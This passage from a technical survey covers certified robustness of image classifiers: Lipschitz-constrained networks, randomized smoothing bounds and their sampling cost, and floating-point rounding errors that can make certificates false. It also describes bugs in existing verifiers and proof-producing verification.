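| Cayley | 21 million | no | 74.6 | 61.4 | 46.4 | 32.1 |
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
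| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Extra training images help more than extra parameters. Quadrupling LipNeXt to 256 million parameters without extra images raised certified accuracy by two points at the smallest radius but lowered it at the others. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Adding generated images to the larger network's training data raised certified accuracy by 6 points at 36/255 and by nearly 12 at 108/255.

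On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for radii of 36/255 and 1. Each cell gives standard accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not reported |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not reported |
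| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

At radius 1 the improvement is about 8 points. At 36/255 the largest LipNeXt leads BRONet by 3.6 points when neither uses generated images. It leads the BRONet that does use them by only half a point, with 23 times as many parameters. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added about one point at each radius.

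Networks built this way are still much less accurate than unconstrained ones. The best LipNeXt reaches 57.0% on ImageNet, while BEiT-large, a pre-trained image classifier that *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) uses as a component, reaches 88.6%. The two also differ in training data and architecture, so the Lipschitz limit may not account for the whole gap.

### Randomized smoothing as a Lipschitz bound

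Randomized smoothing gives any classifier a known Lipschitz constant without changing its weights. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, runs the classifier f on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Let p(x) be the probability that f assigns a noisy copy of x to class A, and let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* proves that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm for every f.

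This follows from the worst case, the classifier that loses the most votes for A when the input moves by δ. The noisy copies of x and of x + δ follow two Gaussian distributions whose density ratio depends only on the position along δ. Among all classifiers with vote share p at x, the worst one votes for A where copies of x + δ are rarest relative to copies of x. That region is a half-space, bounded by a plane perpendicular to δ. If x lies at a distance s inside the plane, A's share is Φ(s/σ) at x and Φ((s − ‖δ‖₂)/σ) at x + δ. So Φ⁻¹(p) falls by exactly ‖δ‖₂/σ for this classifier, and by no more than that for any other.

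The transformed share of class A can therefore fall by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ, and that of a rival B can rise by at most the same amount. The order of the two cannot change within

radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

This is the radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, Φ⁻¹ gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Without the transformation the radius is only 0.5, because the raw share p changes by at most 0.4/σ = 0.8 per unit of distance and must fall from 0.9 to 0.5 before the prediction can change.

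To obtain this bound, the classifier has to recognise images under heavy noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × 55.4 = 27.7, which is 43 times the certified radius. Current systems therefore put a denoiser in front of the classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) follows the common practice of using a diffusion model, which can be an existing one because the certificate makes no assumptions about f.

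### Sampling cost and the probabilistic guarantee

The vote shares cannot be computed exactly, so a program draws n noisy copies of the input and calculates a lower confidence limit for p_A. It uses 1 minus that limit as the upper limit for every rival class. If all n votes go to A and the permitted failure probability is q, the lower limit is q^(1/n), which caps the radius however robust the classifier is. For σ = 0.5, the largest possible radii are as follows.

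| Noisy copies | Failure probability 0.001 | Failure probability 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.82 |

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports results with 100,000 noisy copies of each image and a failure probability of 0.001. With that many copies, certifying 250 ImageNet images, the number in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, takes 25 million runs of the classifier. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run per image, or 50,000 for the entire validation set.

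The guarantee is also probabilistic. With a failure probability of 0.001, up to one image in a thousand may receive a false certificate on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unacceptable where security is critical, and add that greater confidence requires many more samples. The second objection is weaker. When all votes agree, reducing the failure probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 only doubles the number of samples needed for the same radius, because q^(1/n) depends only on (log q)/n. But no number of samples reduces the probability to zero.

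### Why smoothing fails for ℓ∞

As the section on norms showed, the ℓ2 radius needed to cover an ℓ∞ ball grows with √d for d inputs. For changes of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the radius is 1.74. Certifying it with vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1 would require a σ of 1.36, which is more than the range of a pixel value. Under the same conditions, a photograph with 150,528 inputs would require a σ of 9.5.

Changing the noise distribution does not remove the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum et al., 2020) proves that, for a fixed gap between the top two scores, any noise that guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of ε for every base classifier must have variance that grows in proportion to dε² in 99% of the input coordinates. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes that Gaussian noise is already essentially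 the best choice with respect to dimension.

These limits apply to methods that use only the classifier's votes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) proves that no smoothing method can certify useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above 1/√d from the vote share alone, and suggests collecting more information about the base classifier as one way to certify larger radii.

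## Checking that the certificate holds for the network as it runs

Every bound in the previous sections is a theorem about real numbers, but computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. The usual format, float32, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, or about seven decimal digits. Rounding can make a certificate false by distorting the certifier's calculation or by making the running network differ from the real-number function in the theorem.

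### A small example of each error

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, describe a certifier that failed because of a rounding error. They gave it a network with one input x and two scores, wx and −wx, where w is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. The margin's Lipschitz constant is 2w, or about 2.4 × 10⁻³⁸. Computing a Euclidean norm involves squaring this number, and float32 rounds the result, about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, to zero. The certifier returned a constant of 0 and certified every output at every radius, although the label changes at x = 0.

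The example network can show the other error. Suppose its program adds 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 to score B and then subtracts it. In real arithmetic this changes nothing, so the margin on the square of radius 1 is still at least 0.5, and a sound verifier that does its own arithmetic exactly certifies the square. But just above 2²⁴, float32 can store only even whole numbers. At the input (0.1, 1), score B should be 1.1, but the sum 16,777,217.1 rounds to 16,777,218, and the subtraction leaves 2. Score A is 1.6, so the network picks B. At the origin it still picks A with a margin of 1.5, so the certificate is false.

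### Flaws in a certifier, and a verified replacement

The certifier that returned 0 came with GloRo, the training method that adds an "abstain" class. Tobler and colleagues found two more faults in the certifier, both ordinary programming errors.

One error was in its power iteration, which estimates spectral norms. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to each vector's length before rescaling the vector to length 1. For a layer with a single weight of 10⁻⁵, the length before rescaling is 10⁻¹⁰, so the rescaled vector has length 0.09 and keeps shrinking. The program estimated the norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, about 6% too low. To test how serious the error could be, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then scaled one layer's weights down and the next layer's up, which left the network's function essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy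 of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Attacks found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the test images it had certified.

The other fault was that the program certified, at every radius, any output whose scores were all equal, although an input with tied scores lies on the decision boundary.

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about code. The program calculates with exact fractions and uses Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. Each round truncates the numbers to 16 decimal places and adds a bound on the resulting error. The program always rounds square roots up. Dafny checks that whenever the program certifies an output, every real-number network that has this output and obeys these Lipschitz bounds gives the same label to every input within the radius. The proof assumes a few standard facts about norms.

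Exact arithmetic reduced the number of certificates only slightly but took a lot of time. On MNIST, the replacement certified 95.74% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the original program. Computing the norms took 17 minutes on MNIST and 19 hours on CIFAR-10, after which each output took about 8 milliseconds. The replacement accepts only fully connected ReLU networks without constant terms, and it models them in real arithmetic, so it can't detect errors that arise when the network runs.

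### False certificates from rounding in the network

A Lipschitz bound usually overstates how fast the margin falls, and this slack might be enough to absorb the rounding error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether it is, using the verified certifier and its networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

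Murray first looked for any false certificate. The search started at a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the distance to close in on the boundary. It stopped after finding 30 false certificates for each network. Their radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, far below any change that matters in practice. The size depends on the number format, and in float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, the radii were between 4 × 10⁻⁴ and 9 × 10⁻³.

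Murray then attacked the certified test images at the standard ℓ2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, allowing only changes that an eight-bit image can store, and found no false certificate. To refute a certificate, the rounding errors at the original and altered images would have to exceed the slack in the certification check plus the amount by which the bound overstates the fall in the margin. Rounding errors in ordinary float32 networks are much too small for that.

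An adversary who chooses the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray built networks that compute nearly the same functions as the originals in real arithmetic but have rounding errors about a million times larger. Each lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. The certifier's constants didn't change, and it still certified most of the MNIST test images. At the standard radii, attacks refuted the certificates of 24 images on MNIST (0.25% of those certified), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The attacks may have missed other false certificates.

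### A certificate that allows for rounding

No larger Lipschitz constant can repair this, because a network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant. Rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray keeps the real-number constant L and bounds the rounding separately. Let m̂ be the margin that the running network produces. The check for a radius ε around x is

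m̂(x) > Lε + E_centre + E_ball,

where E_centre bounds the gap between the running and the real-number margin at x, and E_ball bounds it at every point of the ball. The proof goes from the running margin at a changed input x′ to the real-number margin there, which costs E_ball. It then moves to x, which costs Lε, and back to the running margin, which costs E_centre.

The program computes the error terms layer by layer. A single float32 operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴. For a sum of n products, the relative error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is about 0.00018 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and it adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number in the calculation can exceed the largest float32 value.

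On the altered example network, rounding near 2²⁴ can change score B by up to 1. Each of the two error terms is therefore at least 1, so their sum exceeds the margin of 1.5 at the origin and the check does not issue a certificate. Murray's certifier likewise rejected every certificate that the attacks had refuted.

This lowers the certified accuracy. A version for use before deployment recovers part of the loss by also running the network in float64, which keeps 53 binary digits, and measuring how much the float32 values differ from the float64 values. In the table, HIGGS is a set of particle-physics measurements and the EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

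| Test set and ℓ2 radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding bounded | Rounding bounded, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS, 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes, 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

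Rounding errors grow with the norm of the input, and the norm of a CIFAR-10 image is about 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. The network's size does not explain the loss on CIFAR-10, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture and loses less than one point. In float16, the method certifies nothing.

DeepPoly, in the ERAN verifier, can also account for rounding, but it adds an error allowance for every product in its analysis. On CIFAR-10, accounting for rounding lowered its certified accuracy from 41.26% to 3.00%, even though Murray's setup undercounted its rounding errors.

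Murray replaced most of the exact fractions in the norm calculation with float64 numbers and tracked their error, which cut the time for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 20 seconds. The proof assistant Rocq has checked the theory, but the program that issues the certificates is unverified Python. Tobler and colleagues verified their code but modelled the network in real arithmetic.

### The same weights on different machines

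Rounding also depends on the order of operations, which varies with the software, the hardware and the number of inputs processed together. In float32, 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ gives 2 when added from left to right. If 2²⁴ comes first, rounding removes each 1 in turn and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic that adds from left to right gives exactly 2, so its bounds exclude the 0 that another machine could produce.

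Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) conclude in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier can be sound for a network computed in real numbers but unsound for the deployed network. They added switches to an MNIST network that make it give wrong answers when the precision or order of the arithmetic changes. With the same weights, software and graphics processor, one modified network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed one. They tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN. All eight missed the switch that depended on precision and the hardest of the three that depended on order, although the latter did not trigger in any environment they tried.

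Szász and colleagues expect that practical soundness will require strong assumptions about the deployment environment. Interval bounds are sound if they follow the network's exact order, precision and rounding rules. Murray's error bound holds for any order of summation, but it doesn't cover fused operations or specialised accelerators. Both experiments that produced large failures used weights chosen to cause them, so the risk is greatest for a user who receives a network and its certificate from someone they don't trust.

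### Wrong answers in the 2026 contest

Most verifiers themselves use floating-point arithmetic, and they are large programs with ordinary bugs. Ladner and colleagues report how many incorrect results or missing counterexamples each tool had in the contest's regular track.

| Tool | Incorrect or missing counterexample | Instances solved |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
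| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples made Agate's counterexamples invalid. Agate received credit for 254 proofs and no counterexamples, so its total doesn't show that its proofs were false.

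A low count is only weak evidence of soundness. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a proof when the samples show no sign of a violation. Its developer calls this method unsound, but the tool received credit for 204 proofs, and only two of its results appear on the list. The contest can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, which changes the problem. The example network, for instance, picks A whenever both inputs are within 1.49995 of zero, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, the point (1.50005, 0), where the margin is −0.00005, would count as a counterexample.

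In 2026 the input of a counterexample had to satisfy the limits exactly. The organisers ran it through the network with a fixed version of the software and checked the output. If the output missed the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof. They acknowledge that their reference run also rounds, so cases very close to the boundary can still depend on the machine.

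### Benchmarks with known answers

If a test instance has a planted counterexample, developers know that any proof a verifier reports for it is wrong, without needing another tool to find the error. Zhou and colleagues mix such instances with an equal number of ordinary ones before filtering, so that developers can't assume every instance has a counterexample. In the 2025 contest's version every instance had one, and Kaulen and colleagues note that any reported proof therefore probably indicated a bug. The benchmark of encoded logical formulas serves the same purpose, because its designer knew in advance which formulas had a solution. A verifier that passes these tests may still have bugs that they don't trigger.

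### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can instead output its proof, so that users need to trust only the checker. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), the proof is a tree that follows the verifier's case splits, and each branch ends in a contradiction.

In the seven-step proof for the example network, one of the final pieces has the first neuron on and the second off. A counterexample there would have to satisfy 1.5 + h₃ − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0. The network and the square also require x₁ − h₃ ≤ 0 and x₂ − 1 ≤ 0. Adding the three inequalities cancels every variable and leaves 0.5 ≤ 0, which is false. Farkas' lemma guarantees that any set of linear inequalities without a solution has multipliers that produce such a contradiction. The checker therefore only has to multiply, add and confirm that the pieces cover the whole set. If numerical error led the verifier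 to a false conclusion about a piece, the check fails there.

The checker must also be correct. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that the checker inside Marabou, a verifier that produces such proofs, is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) rewrites it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover, and proves the code correct, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

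Proofs can also be very long, partly because verifiers save many intermediate results that the final argument doesn't need. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) removes these results, which made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%.

Many fast verifiers replace the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all of the original's. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose one proof that the simpler network satisfies the property and another that it covers the original. They call the work preliminary. *TorchLean* checks an outside verifier's bounds by computing its own. It accepts a bound looser than its own, but a tighter one needs a further proof.

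Zhou and colleagues note that proof production works only with particular verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest. Even a checked proof can apply only to the real-number version of the network. Murray, for example, lists Marabou among the tools that assume real arithmetic throughout.

### How to judge a published certificate

- Norm, radius and input scaling: a radius of 0.3 on MNIST may be in ℓ∞ or ℓ2, and the ℓ2 certificate guarantees an ℓ∞ radius 28 times smaller. Murray's radius for HIGGS is in standardised units.
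- Inputs tested: look for the number of inputs, how the researchers chose them and whether wrong answers count. On HIGGS, the real-arithmetic check certified 82.88% of the inputs, although the network classified only 71.91% correctly. Its certified accuracy was 62.69%.
- Global or local constant: check that a local Lipschitz constant covers the whole claimed radius.
- Direction of each approximation: Lipschitz constants and norms must err upwards and margin bounds downwards, which rules out power iteration and sampled gradients.
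- Arithmetic: check the precision of both the certifier and the network, and whether the bound includes the network's rounding. For ordinary float32 networks at standard radii, leaving it out is probably harmless. For weights from an untrusted source, it isn't.
- Timeouts: count undecided inputs as uncertified, and compare the certified accuracies of two networks only if the verifier, time limit and hardware were similar.
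- Deployed model: the certificate covers particular weights, preprocessing and number format. If someone later prunes the network or converts it to eight-bit numbers, the new version needs its own certificate or a proven bound on how far its outputs differ from the original's.
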